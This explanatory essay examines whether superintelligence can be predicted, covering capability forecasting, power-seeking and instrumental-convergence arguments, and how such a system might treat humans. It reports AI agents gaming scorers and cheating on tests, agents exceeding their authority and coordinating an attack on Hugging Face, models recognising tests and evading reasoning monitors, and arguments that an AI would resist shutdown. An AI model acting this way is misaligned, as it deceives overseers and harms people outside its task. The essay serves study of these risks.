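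Yampolskiy concludes that unpredictability means AI can never be "100% safe", although people can still make it safer. His conclusion depends on a further premise, that some of the unpredictable actions would be harmful. Deep Blue's moves were unpredictable but could not hurt anyone, because it could only choose chess moves. The premise is much more plausible for a system that can send emails and order materials from a laboratory.

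Alfonseca and colleagues argued in 2021 that no single procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether running it is safe for humans. They relied on the fact that the halting problem is unsolvable, meaning that no procedure can tell for every program whether it will ever stop. Someone could write an AI that runs another program and starts hurting people if that program stops. A procedure that could always tell whether such an AI was safe would therefore solve the halting problem.

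Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, explain why this proves less than it seems to. By the same reasoning, no procedure can decide for every program whether it will behave like a calculator, yet engineers build reliable calculators because they only need to check the one they are building. An exact forecast may also be unnecessary. Yampolskiy cites the physicists Israeli and Goldenfeld, who studied processes that nobody can predict in detail except by running them step by step. They found that some become predictable when one ignores the small-scale details.

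Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum still suspect that highly intelligent systems are unpredictable, for a different reason. They assume that no intelligent agent can know for certain what it will decide before it has thought the matter through. If a simple procedure could predict whether an AI would do harm, the AI could run the procedure on itself and learn what it will decide before thinking it through. So they argue that no such procedure can exist.

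They admit that they have no argument from first principles for the assumption, and it seems too broad. A person can predict that a decision will fall within certain limits without predicting the decision itself. A woman choosing a restaurant, for example, may not know where she will eat, but she knows that she won't rob the place. The argument also concerns only certainty, so it would not rule out a procedure that found an AI 99.9% likely to stay harmless.

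### What the chess example leaves out

Deep Blue's observers knew its goal, the rules of chess limited what it could do, and everyone agreed on what counted as winning. People who try to predict a superintelligence may have none of these advantages.

The goal is the most important of the three. Someone who knows that AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, is trying to win may not need to predict each of its moves. But Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that in general the goal is what people need to find out. If a system's goal is just a summary of how it tends to behave, nobody can know the goal without predicting the behaviour. If the goal is something the system acquired in training, its developers may be wrong about what it learned.

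Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give the example of a robot that engineers train to find a red square in a maze. It gets good at this, and the engineers conclude that it wants to solve mazes. But it may have learned to prefer red floors, in which case it might start painting the ground red once it is outside and has paint. Engineers could avoid the problem by writing the goal directly into the system, but Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider this a fantasy for systems that learn by training, as today's most capable ones do.

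An observer who is confident that an agent will succeed, but doesn't know its goal, can predict little about what the world will look like. If the passenger in the airport example got into a stranger's car by mistake, she might be sure that the driver would reach his destination, but she would have no idea where she would end up.

Suppose an observer gives a 60% chance that a system pursues the goal its developers intended and a 40% chance that it pursues some other goal. If the system achieves whatever it pursues half the time, the intended result has a probability of 30% and the other result 20%. If it becomes capable enough to succeed 99% of the time, those probabilities rise to about 59% and 40%. The observer can now be almost sure that the system will succeed, but knows no more than before about whether people will like the result.

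Observers who know a system's goal may still be unable to predict much of the outcome. Yampolskiy notes that they may know the goal only in abstract terms, such as "make the world better", which different people would interpret differently. He also notes that most ways to reach a goal have bad side effects. Side effects do not matter in chess, where only the result counts, but the friend who drives to the airport might get there on time by running over a pedestrian.

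The rules of chess also give observers a complete list of the legal moves. The article *Rich domain* calls a domain rich if its known workings do not let people set firm limits on what can happen in it. It orders examples from abstract tic-tac-toe through chess and Go to the human brain, the internet and the real world. Tic-tac-toe in the real world comes after Go because the players and the board are part of a much more complicated world. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* describes a hypothetical machine that can't do better than a draw at tic-tac-toe. The machine turns some of its transistors into a radio, gets onto the internet and offers a bystander $20,000 to punch its opponent. The example is far-fetched, but an observer who had listed only the nine squares would not have considered it.

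### What people have claimed to know anyway

Vinge called the future after the singularity unknowable, but in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* (1993) he also predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. Someone who knew nothing about that future could not say that the human era would be over.

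The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the physicist Michael Nielsen objected to Vinge's claim, and Yampolskiy quotes their replies. Bostrom expected, for example, that a superintelligence would spread through space in all directions at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. He also thought that if several independent superintelligences competed, economic theory would predict some of their behaviour. Each would presumably pay no more for energy than the energy was worth to it.

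Bostrom suggested that one could predict the future from the values of the people who create the first superintelligence. They could influence its values, and its technology would let it reshape the world to fit those values. Each plausible set of values therefore defines what he called an attractor, a state of the world that contains as much as possible of what those values favour. The world would tend to settle into one of these states, much as a ball settles at the bottom of a bowl wherever it starts. A forecaster could then list the likely attractors without knowing how the world would reach any of them, which extends Vingean uncertainty from a game to the whole world.

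The argument assumes that the creators succeed in giving the system their values, but they could fail, as with the robot and the red paint. Even when the value is known, the resulting world may be hard to picture. If a superintelligence wanted as much happiness as possible, for example, nobody today could say what physical arrangement would produce it. Bostrom's prediction about space depends less on the system's values because it relies on instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different final goals would seek the same means, in this case matter and energy. His economic prediction requires several competing superintelligences, and he suspected there might be only one.

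Nielsen took "unknowable" to mean "unpredictable" and found it "ridiculous" to claim that nobody could make useful predictions. He wrote that predictions might be much less reliable than they are today, but people could still rule out some possibilities, for instance by using the laws of physics. Nothing travels faster than light, so a superintelligence on Earth would have to wait at least six minutes for a reply from Mars.

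Exclusions of this kind hold for any goal, but they settle few of the questions people care about most, because physics allows both a world without cancer and a world without humans. In a more recent talk, *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen argues that the fundamental danger is the raw power that superintelligence would give, together with lower barriers to making dangerous technologies. This prediction is more relevant to those questions, and it does not depend on the system's goals either.

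Chaos also rules out some possibilities. Amodei named chaotic systems as a case where more intelligence helps little, and Jeffrey Heninger of the research group AI Impacts worked out a detailed example, a simplified pinball table on which a ball bounces between three round disks. Each disk has a radius R of 2 cm, and the gaps between them have a length L of 5 cm.

Heninger compared two paths that start almost in the same place. Because the disks are round, the two balls hit a disk at slightly different angles and leave it in slightly different directions. By the time they reach the next disk, the distance between them has grown by a factor of at least

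2L / R = 2 × 5 / 2 = 5.

An error the size of an atom, 10^−10 m, therefore grows after 12 bounces to at least 5^12 × 10^−10 m, or about 2.4 cm. This is more than the radius of a disk, so a ball predicted to hit the middle of the next disk might miss it completely. Heninger argues that nobody can set the ball's starting position more precisely than an atom's width, because under quantum mechanics a more precise position would make its speed less certain. No intelligence can therefore predict the ball's path beyond 12 bounces.

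Better instruments help up to that point. Someone who knew the ball's position to a thousandth of a millimetre could predict about six bounces, and a superintelligence with instruments ten thousand times more precise could predict about twelve.

*Will AI take over*, published in The Conversation, argues that there is no risk of a runaway AI because chaos and quantum theory limit prediction. It claims that a growing intelligence would at some point be unable to improve its predictions, and so could not become more intelligent. But a limit on intelligence is reassuring only if it is close to the human level, and nothing in the pinball calculation suggests that it is. A system could be no better than people at predicting pinball and still be far better at designing viruses.

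Heninger also explains that some people are much better at pinball than others because they keep the ball away from the parts of the table where its path is chaotic. They catch it with the flippers and shoot it up ramps that return it to them. A superintelligence could similarly choose plans that did not depend on chaotic events, so chaos limits what it could foresee more than what it could achieve. It might be unable to predict next month's weather, for example, but it could build a factory that worked in any weather.

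### Strategies that nobody can imagine

People may also fail to predict what a superintelligence does because they never think of it. Yudkowsky (2015) calls an agent *cognitively uncontainable* in a domain if people cannot hold all of its possible strategies in their minds or say precisely what it can and can't do. A strong chess program is uncontainable on the board for a beginner, who can't imagine everything it might play, but it is containable in the wider world because the beginner knows that it won't reach out and knock over the pieces.

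In the strong form of uncontainability, people would not recognise the winning strategy even if someone showed it to them. Arbital gives the example of someone in the eleventh century who wants to cool a house. He would understand a plan to run cold river water over the walls, but he would not recognise a drawing of an air conditioner as a solution, because he lacks the facts that explain why it works.

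The article *Strong uncontainability* gives two general reasons to expect this from a superintelligence. First, some domains are complicated and only partly understood. Many of the known weaknesses in human psychology, for instance, came as a surprise, so there are probably more. Second, people in the tenth century could not have checked the best modern solutions to most of their problems, and it would be odd if the present generation were the first with nothing fundamental left to learn.

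Yampolskiy also quotes two arguments on the other side. The first is that people understand some fields well enough to rule out certain outcomes. Chemists, for example, can say that even an arbitrarily smart agent could not turn lead into gold with ordinary chemicals. The second is weaker. The absence of visible alien civilisations is some evidence against faster-than-light travel, because if such travel were possible, it would be even harder to explain why nobody has arrived. These arguments suggest that uncontainability differs from field to field. A superintelligence would be more likely to surprise people in how it persuaded them than in how it mixed chemicals.

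Some writers compare people with animals instead. Astral Codex Ten's blog post *Practically a Book Review* lists ways in which a superintelligent AI might destroy the world, such as a bioweapon or a nuclear war that it tricked the military into starting. The last is a method beyond human imagination, just as much of what people do is beyond a gorilla's. In CNA's *How would AI kill all humans?*, the AI researcher Toby Walsh illustrates the same idea with a dog having to imagine thermonuclear war, and calls it an "annoying catch-22".

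The comparison with a dog is imperfect because people can learn about things they cannot picture, such as ten-dimensional spaces, while a dog has no language in which anyone could explain a nuclear weapon to it. Wolpert (2022) gives this advantage less weight in *What can we know about that which we cannot even imagine?* He stresses how "horribly limited" human language is and argues that this limits human thought. If he is right, a superintelligence might have plans that nobody could explain to a person. But people could still describe some of the results in ordinary words without understanding the plans.

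A harder objection is that nobody can test a claim about unimaginable strategies. *The Futility of Intelligence* takes statements about superhuman intelligence and replaces the word "intelligence" with "magic", so that one of them says superhuman magic can use the internet to gain physical manipulators. It then asks whether the new statements convey any less than the originals. If they do not, "intelligence" was only a label for something unexplained.

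Yudkowsky faced the same problem with Kasparov. He could not predict Kasparov's moves, but because he believed in Kasparov's skill, he predicted a win, and a draw or a loss would count against that belief. The same test works for claims about AI. A single defeat would refute the claim "This program will beat any human at chess, though I can't say how," whereas "A superintelligence could do something we can't imagine" is compatible with anything that might happen.

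The claim that a superintelligence would defeat humanity in some unknown way lies between the two. It predicts a result, but the only direct test would be a disaster. Researchers can test parts of it earlier, for example by checking whether an AI system breaks into a computer network by a route the defenders had not considered. Success would be evidence that the system can surprise experts in that field, but it would not show that the system could win a conflict with all of humanity, in which people could also cut its power or destroy its computers.

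## How predictable today's AI systems have been

AI companies release more capable models every few months, so people can compare what they expected of each model with what it did. None of these models is a superintelligence, but each was new to the people who had to predict it. General capability has been fairly easy to forecast, specific skills have been harder, and behaviour has been the hardest.

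### General capability

Developers measure models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks. A benchmark stops being useful for comparing new models once they all score close to 100%. The research organisation Epoch AI therefore combines many benchmarks (41, according to its *Overview*) into a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index.

The method comes from educational testing, where examiners have to compare students who sat different exams. As Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains, each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope a. The model's expected score on the benchmark is

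1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))).

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it, and the slope determines how quickly the score changes around that point. Epoch estimates the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from a large table of benchmark scores. It sets the scale by assigning 130 points to Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) and 150 to GPT-5 (August 2025). The calculation doesn't use release dates or computing power, so it doesn't force capability scores to rise steadily over time.

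The best score has risen steadily anyway. Between September 2024 and June 2026, 13 models set a new record, and the best score rose by about 14 points a year. In Epoch's data, all 13 are within about 2.2 points of a straight line, partly because Epoch fitted the line to these same models. No model set a record in the rest of the summer, and by the end of August the line had reached 165 while the best score was still 162.5. For a model that set a record on November 12, Epoch's 90% prediction interval ran from 164.5 to 174.1, a range equal to about eight months of progress.

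The line starts in September 2024 because OpenAI released the first reasoning models that month, which work through a problem at length before they answer. For earlier models, the best score had risen by only about 6 points a year. Extending that older line to June 2026 would have given a score of about 144, almost 19 points too low. The error is nearly as large as the difference between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. Extending the line works while developers improve their models in broadly the same way, but it does not predict new methods.

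Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested several curves by fitting them to early data and checking how well they predicted the performance of later models. On three of four measures, the best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Some upward-bending curves did almost as well but would give very different forecasts for 2030. Those three measures rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and developers can easily train models to improve. The fourth measure, based on unusual machine-learning tasks with only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.

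Some critics question what the index measures. *General capability*, a forum post, compares it with IQ, where the step from 115 to 130 need not be the same increase in intelligence as the step from 85 to 100. If the same is true of the index, the straightness of the line depends partly on the scale. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* points out that some tests are trivial for people and hard for AI, and tries measuring four separate abilities instead of one. Epoch can still predict the next score despite these objections, but they make it harder to say what a model with that score will be able to do.

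### Single abilities

The formula shows how scores on one benchmark can rise quickly while the index rises slowly. ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, has a slope of 0.21, so a model needs about 13 more index points to go from 20% to 80%, which takes about 11 months at the current rate. WeirdML, the benchmark behind Epoch's fourth measure, has a slope of 0.08, so the same improvement takes about 35 points, or two and a half years.

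Scores on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, rose even faster. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, scored below 10%. Claude Fable 5 scored 88% in June 2026, on the second version of the problem set. Between those two releases, the best score on the index rose from 153 to 162.5, and both index scores lie close to the straight line. By September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* claimed 98% for the company's new model.

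A forecaster who trusted the index could still have missed this, because she also needed to know the slope. Suppose the best model scores 2% on a new benchmark. If the slope is 0.21, the model is about 19 index points short of scoring 50%, and new models should reach that score in about 16 months. If the slope is 0.08, the gap is 49 points, which should take three and a half years to close. While every model scores close to zero, it is hard to tell from the results which slope is right, so a skill is hardest to predict before any model has it, which is when people would most like a warning.

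### Behaviour

An observer can infer little from a model's capabilities about how it will use them. One of the best-known surprises came when Betley and colleagues (2025) took GPT-4o, which OpenAI had trained to be helpful and harmless, and trained it further on about 6,000 examples of an assistant writing code with security flaws and not mentioning them. They then asked it questions unrelated to code. On a selected set of these questions, the retrained model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave none. The researchers called the effect *emergent misalignment*.

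In their control experiments, as summarised in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on insecure code that the examples presented as educational. The effect therefore depended on the code's apparent purpose as well as its flaws. But this explanation came after the result. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues, 2025) reports that a survey of experts before publication showed the result was highly unexpected. The same effect would surprise researchers less today because they now know to look for it.

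A more serious surprise came in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes a six-day investigation at OpenAI's offices by two employees of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one of Redwood Research. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, about 1,200 agents in separate environments used a message board that OpenAI had not authorised, and about 700 joined the attack.

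The review's investigators inferred that the agents mainly wanted to find out how the test's scoring program worked. Greenblatt's summary (2026) describes days of coordinated effort to make the scorer accept cheating. According to noze, 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed, so the records they used to infer the agents' motive were not fully reliable.

Cheating on a test is a familiar failure in AI systems. Someone who knew that the agents were pursuing a high score could have predicted that they would try to cheat, but it was much harder to foresee that hundreds would cooperate to break into another company. One investigator titled her personal account *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. The case resembles Vingean uncertainty, except that OpenAI had wanted the agents to solve the tasks, so anyone who relied on that intended goal would have been wrong about the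 result as well as the method.

OpenAI then tested newer models on a scenario based on the incident. GPT-5.6 Sol exceeded its authority in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none, according to company figures in The Insider's *OpenAI выпустила GPT‑6 Astra*. GPT-6 Astra's perfect result on this test didn't guarantee that the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, would be good enough to release. OpenAI held that version back in late September because it wasn't as good as the company wanted at "staying within scope and authorization" and at telling users what kind of work it had done, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

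The decision also shows that developers can sometimes catch problems they did not predict. OpenAI found the problem before release and cut off its most capable models' internet access before it resumed training them. Developers need to know less about what a system would do online if it has no internet connection.

### Forecasting and correcting failures

Some failures are rare enough to be missed in testing but common enough to matter in use. If a model does something dangerous once in 100,000 conversations, a test of 1,000 conversations has about a 1% chance of revealing it. In a product with ten million conversations a day, it would happen about 100 times daily.

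In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated how likely each prompt in a sample was to make a model misbehave. The highest probability in a sample rises in a regular way as the sample grows, so they could forecast some rare misbehaviour across as many as a thousand times more prompts than they had tested. This is evidence that people can predict behaviour they have not yet seen, but the method applies to the same model and to similar prompts. A superintelligence would be a different model in situations that nobody had sampled.

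Researchers have also become better at correcting known failures. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave AI agents ten such failures to correct, including deception and sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong. For each failure, five agents proposed ways to retrain a small model so that it would score better on three to five benchmarks. The researchers hid one further benchmark from the agents.

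For all ten failures, the best method also improved the result on the hidden benchmark. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger, so in these cases a small model's behaviour was a useful guide to a larger one's. But in two runs on sycophancy, the full group of agents closed only 23% and 29% of the gap between the original scores and perfect ones. When the agents worked on a single benchmark, the improvement did not generalise.

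Chen and colleagues also had a weaker AI train a stronger one, which is closer to the case that matters for superintelligence. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The retrained model scored 65% in an automated audit of its behaviour, compared with 72% for the fully trained version that Anthropic released. Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 were only two points apart on Epoch's index, or less than two months of progress, so the experiment provides little evidence about a system far more capable than its trainers.

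The method needs a benchmark for each failure, and nobody had one for emergent misalignment before it was discovered. As future work, Chen and colleagues suggest training a forecaster to predict the failures of the next generation of models from those of earlier ones. Their agents also needed monitoring, because 39 of the 1,601 methods they proposed involved cheating, most often by resubmitting the same model in the hope of getting a higher score by chance.

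In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues worry more about honest mistakes. Much alignment research has no clear score, and people and AI systems may overlook the same systematic errors in it. A developer could then wrongly conclude from a convincing body of research that the next system is safe. Chen and colleagues accept that their results may not apply to this kind of research.

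### From present systems to superintelligence

Extending Epoch's line to superintelligence means assuming that developers will keep improving their models at the present rate, although that rate has already changed once. It would also require harder benchmarks. Epoch includes a model in the index only if at least four of its benchmark scores lie between 10% and 90%, and a superintelligence would probably score close to 100% on all the current ones. In some subjects, people might be unable to mark the answers to harder tests.

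Predictions about behaviour depend on more assumptions. Training that works on today's models would have to work on a far more capable one, and people would still have to be able to recognise bad work. New kinds of failure would have to appear first in systems too weak to do much damage. That model would also have to behave the same way in tests as it does elsewhere, and this assumption is already in doubt.

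Suppose a system misbehaves in 10% of situations when it doesn't think it is being tested, and never when it does. If it recognises 90% of tests, its developers will measure a failure rate of 1%. If a later version recognises 99% of them, the measured rate will fall tenfold, to 0.1%, although the system behaves no better in ordinary use.

Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, showed more signs of recognising that it was being tested than GPT-6 Astra had. He expects future versions to always recognise this unless OpenAI changes course, but that is a guess based on a short series of models. Recognising a test also doesn't necessarily make a model behave better. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a test at the time, and their interest in the scorer made their behaviour worse.

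Researchers can try to make tests more realistic. In some experiments, Chen and colleagues rejected any training method that made a model more aware of being tested. Developers can also read the reasoning a model writes before it acts, which may reveal that it has recognised a test or is planning something it should not do. But OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading this kind of monitoring in some tests.

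## How a superintelligence might treat humans

Developers who read a model's reasoning learn, at best, what it is planning now. To predict how a superintelligence would treat people once nobody could overrule it, they would also need to know its goals. Writers make very different assumptions about those goals, which explains much of their disagreement about whether a superintelligence would kill people, trade with them or look after them.

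### Goals and the means to reach them

In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), Nick Bostrom argued for two claims about the goals of intelligent agents. One is the orthogonality thesis, which says that an agent with almost any level of intelligence could have almost any final goal, meaning something it wants for its own sake. *Instrumental Divergence*, by the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, gives examples of a superintelligence whose only goal is to make paperclips, dance the Macarena or reshape the Earth into a tetrahedron.

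According to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any goal. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at finding ways to reach a goal, whatever the goal is, though people expect an intelligent person to have sensible goals. If programmers reverse the scoring in a chess program, it will look for the fastest way to lose as skilfully as it used to look for a win. The thesis only concerns which combinations are possible, not how likely a superintelligence is to want something like paperclips.

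Bostrom's other claim, instrumental convergence, is that very different goals lead to similar behaviour. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro had already argued this in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). Even a robot built only to win at chess would resist being switched off, because it can't win games while it is off. Bostrom listed five means that would serve a wide range of final goals: survival, keeping one's present goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources.

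Together, the two claims suggest that a superintelligence might have goals that have nothing to do with people and still want the land, energy and materials that people depend on. Bostrom took this as a reason to think catastrophe is the default outcome, although he hedged many of the steps in his argument.

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) states part of the argument mathematically. Its model is an agent in a simplified world of separate states. A reward function gives each state a number, and the agent always takes the actions that bring it the most reward.

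Suppose such an agent faces two doors. The left door leads to a switch that turns it off permanently. The right door leads to three rooms, and the agent can stay in any of them for as long as it likes. Someone assigns the rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 to the four possible outcomes, which are being off or staying in one of the three rooms. There are 24 ways to do this, and only 6 of them give the highest reward to being off. In the other 18, or three-quarters, the agent does best by avoiding the switch.

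Any four different numbers would give the same result. The general theorem covers cases where one action can lead to a copy of every long-run outcome that a second action offers, and perhaps to others as well. Turner and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, at least as many ways of shuffling the rewards favour the first action as the second. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), a follow-up by Turner and Tadepalli, showed that the tendency gets stronger as the number of alternatives grows. In the video game Pac-Man, perhaps only one reward function in a million would make it best to die immediately.

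Turner and colleagues define an agent's power in a given state as how well it could do from there, on average, across many reward functions. An agent usually has more options if it stays on than if it is shut off, so staying on counts as seeking power. Their proof doesn't require the agent to have anything like human ambition, and they made this point in reply to critics who call the worry about power-seeking anthropomorphic.

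Turner and colleagues' theorem covers agents that always find the best action in a small, fully visible world. They expect the conclusion to hold more widely but have not proved it, and they do not yet understand formally when power-seeking takes power away from others. Engineers also don't choose reward functions at random. If they managed to build a system whose strongest goal was to switch off when asked, it wouldn't matter that most other reward functions would have made it resist.

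Gallow doubts that even random goals would lead to the behaviour on Bostrom's list. He points out that being a billionaire might help him get what he wants, but he is unlikely to try to become one, because he doesn't value the money more than the time it would take. Resources could likewise be useful to an AI without being worth the trouble of getting them. An AI that only wanted to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would waste time by developing new technology.

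In Gallow's model, an agent has random desires about every way the world could turn out. In a single choice between two actions, it is equally likely to prefer either. With three or more actions, it is slightly more likely to prefer those whose results are more certain. In one example with three actions, the probabilities of preferring each are 38%, 33% and 29%. Gallow also finds biases towards keeping one's present desires and towards actions that leave more choices for later, but none towards survival or resources as such. He concludes that these biases "at best weakly support" Bostrom's forecast.

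The two results differ partly because they treat being switched off differently. In the example with the doors, being off is a single state. When a real system shuts down, the world can carry on without it in countless ways, and a random desire could concern any of them. But Gallow's single choices leave out the main reason to gather resources, which is to be better placed for later choices, and the bias he finds towards keeping choices open partly supports Bostrom's view.

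In *Artificial Intelligence*, Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini point out a limit to both results. The goals of future systems will depend on what developers intend and how they train the systems, so a random draw from all possible goals may be a poor guide to what those goals will be, whatever the mathematics shows.

The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the case for catastrophe needs a strong version of instrumental convergence, in which the AI would seek so much power that humanity ended up with almost none, and that none of the leading defences establishes this version. His earlier paper, *What power seeking theorems do not show*, raised related objections to the mathematical results on power-seeking. It is fairly easy to show that agents seek power if "power" only means the ability to achieve one's goals, but this doesn't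 show that people would be left powerless. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories* (2025), compare AI systems with nation-states. A state that seeks power doesn't necessarily wipe out all its competitors, since it may care at least a little about their people.

Sharadin claims in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that Bostrom's argument requires an account of what it is for a means to "promote" a goal. For example, a lottery ticket slightly raises a person's chance of affording a house, but it isn't obvious that everyone who wants a house has a reason to buy a ticket.

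Thorstad's objection is weaker for a superintelligence than for a system with ordinary abilities. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), the philosopher Christian Tarsney finds some truth in instrumental convergence but doubts that it predicts much, because observers often can't tell which option brings more power unless they know the agent's goals. Money might be more useful for one goal and political allies for another. He adds that instrumental convergence predicts more about an agent with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. Control over nearly everything would include both money and allies. Such an agent would still have to decide that the attempt was worth the risk.

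Existing systems provide some evidence that an AI will seek extra access when its task calls for it. In the Machine Intelligence Research Institute article *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Yudkowsky describes a case in which OpenAI asked its model o1-preview to break into a computer and read a secret string. The computer had failed to start because of a bug. The model scanned the network, found a badly configured program that controlled the test machines, and used it to start a new copy of the target with a command that printed the secret. This is a small-scale example of instrumental convergence, but it is much weaker evidence about whether a system would seek power far beyond what its task required.

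### Indifference

A superintelligence could harm people without disliking them. Hawking made this point in his last book, quoted in the World Economic Forum's *These were Stephen Hawking's last bold predictions on AI, superhumans, and aliens*. Someone who runs a hydroelectric project may flood an anthill without hating ants. Hawking thought the real risk with AI "isn't malice, but competence", because AI will be so good at achieving its goals that people will be in trouble if those goals conflict with their own.

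*But why would the AI kill us?*, by Nate Soares of MIRI, explains why a superintelligence might kill humans. Soares assumes that the AI doesn't care about people at all and could always use more resources. It could use the energy in living things, and if it surrounded the Sun with solar collectors, the Earth would freeze. He adds that people who have built one superintelligence might build another, and the AI might find it easier to kill them than to guard against a second one forever.

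In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell compares humans to gorillas. His "gorilla problem" is whether humans can keep their supremacy and autonomy in a world with machines much more intelligent than they are. Gorillas are stronger than people, but their future depends on what people decide to do with their forests. The comparison fits a permanent loss of control better than it fits extinction, because it requires only that gorillas have no say in their future, not that people kill them all.

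Neither the ant comparison nor the gorilla comparison is close, for much the same reason as with Hawking's aliens. Neither animal designed humans, although Russell notes that the ancestors of today's gorillas started the line that led to people. AI developers do shape their systems, at least until a system can deceive or resist them. How much this difference helps depends on whether the training works.

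Having designed the superintelligence could also make things worse for people. An anthill can't build a rival to the power company or switch off its turbines, so it poses no threat to the company. A superintelligence's makers might be able to build a rival or switch it off, so it might well see them as a threat, as Soares suggests.

People's treatment of animals is also more mixed than the comparisons imply. People have destroyed many anthills, but ants are still widespread because people have no use for most of the places where ants live. Mountain gorillas nearly went extinct but have recovered to more than a thousand because some people care enough to pay for guards and vets. An indifferent superintelligence would leave people alone only if it had no use for what they need, and Soares assumes it would want everything.

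### Exchange

Humans might survive because they have something to sell to a superintelligence. Economists have known for two centuries that a country can gain from trade even with a partner that is better at producing everything. This principle, called comparative advantage, also applies to workers and machines.

Suppose an AI can make 100 designs or 10 repairs in an hour, while a woman can make one design or one repair. The AI is better at both, but in the time it takes to do one repair, it could make 10 designs, whereas she could make only one. If she does repairs in exchange for 5 designs each, both gain. After an eight-hour day she has 40 designs, compared with the 8 she could have made herself. The AI gives up 40 designs for 8 repairs, whereas doing the repairs itself would have meant making 80 fewer designs.

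Now suppose the land and energy that keep her alive for a day could instead run machines that make 200 designs. The AI would never pay more than 10 designs for a repair, so she can earn at most 80 a day. If she has to rent the land at its market price, she can't afford to live. If the AI can also build a robot that does each repair for the cost of one design, the most she can earn drops to 8 a day. Both sides still gain from trade, but the theory doesn't guarantee that her share is enough to live on.

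A human trading with an AI would be safe if she owned her land and the AI respected her ownership. But an AI strong enough to take the land would gain 200 designs a day by doing so, compared with 40 from trading with her at the original price. MIRI's essay makes the same point with horses, which people sent to glue factories after cars replaced them. The usual calculation of comparative advantage is based on the assumption that both parties continue to exist.

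Katja Grace of AI Impacts is more hopeful about trade. In *We don't trade with ants*, Grace (2023) argues that people don't trade with ants because nobody can explain a job to an ant, and an ant may be unable to keep a promise. People often assume the reason is that ants have nothing to offer, but ants could clean pipes, chase other insects away from crops and carry glue into small cracks. Grace estimates that a million ants eat about $3 worth of sugar a day. For $5 they could probably clean the floor of a small cafeteria, where a human cleaner costs around $35 an hour.

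People and AI systems can talk to each other, so this obstacle would not arise. Even an unskilled creature can sometimes offer to get out of the way. A household would put out a plate of honey if all the ants agreed to leave, and people could similarly promise not to sabotage a superintelligence's power stations. But each side would have to trust the other's promise, and a lack of such trust is also why some wars happen. Ants can do things that people cannot, whereas Grace accepts that AI may at some point be able to do everything people can. She thinks people might remain useful for some niche tasks for a while, even next to a very powerful AI.

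The economist Henry Thompson (2025) models a superintelligence that wants wealth and doesn't care about people. He finds that it often does better to leave them part of what they produce. If several superintelligences compete, people can flee from the greediest one. If there is only one, it profits from their future work, so it has a reason not to ruin them, just as a dictator who plans to stay in power has a reason not to ruin the country. And if it has no long-term interest in them, people can still refuse to produce more unless it pays them.

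Suppose people produce 100 units a year and would starve if the ruler took everything. A ruler who takes it all gets 100 once, while one who takes half each year has 150 after three years. But if machines could use the same land to produce 300 a year, a ruler who doesn't care about people would gain more by replacing them. In all three of Thompson's cases, people's bargaining power comes from their output, so they lose it once something else can produce more with the resources that keep them alive.

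### A slight preference for human survival

Keeping people alive might cost a superintelligence so little that it would only need to care about them slightly. Yudkowsky considers an AI that has surrounded the Sun with collectors and could leave a hole so that light still reaches the Earth. The Earth has a radius r of about 6,400 km and is d = 150 million km from the Sun, so the share of sunlight it receives is

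πr² / 4πd² = (r / 2d)² ≈ 4.5 × 10^−10,

or about 4.5 parts in ten billion.

A superintelligence would need some reason to spare the Earth, even if doing so meant giving up only a tiny share of the solar system's resources. Some people conclude that it would leave the Earth alone because the solar system is so big, but Yudkowsky replies that a billionaire with $170 billion won't give a stranger $77 just because it is a similarly tiny share of his wealth. Still, because a superintelligence would be giving up so little, a very weak reason could be enough.

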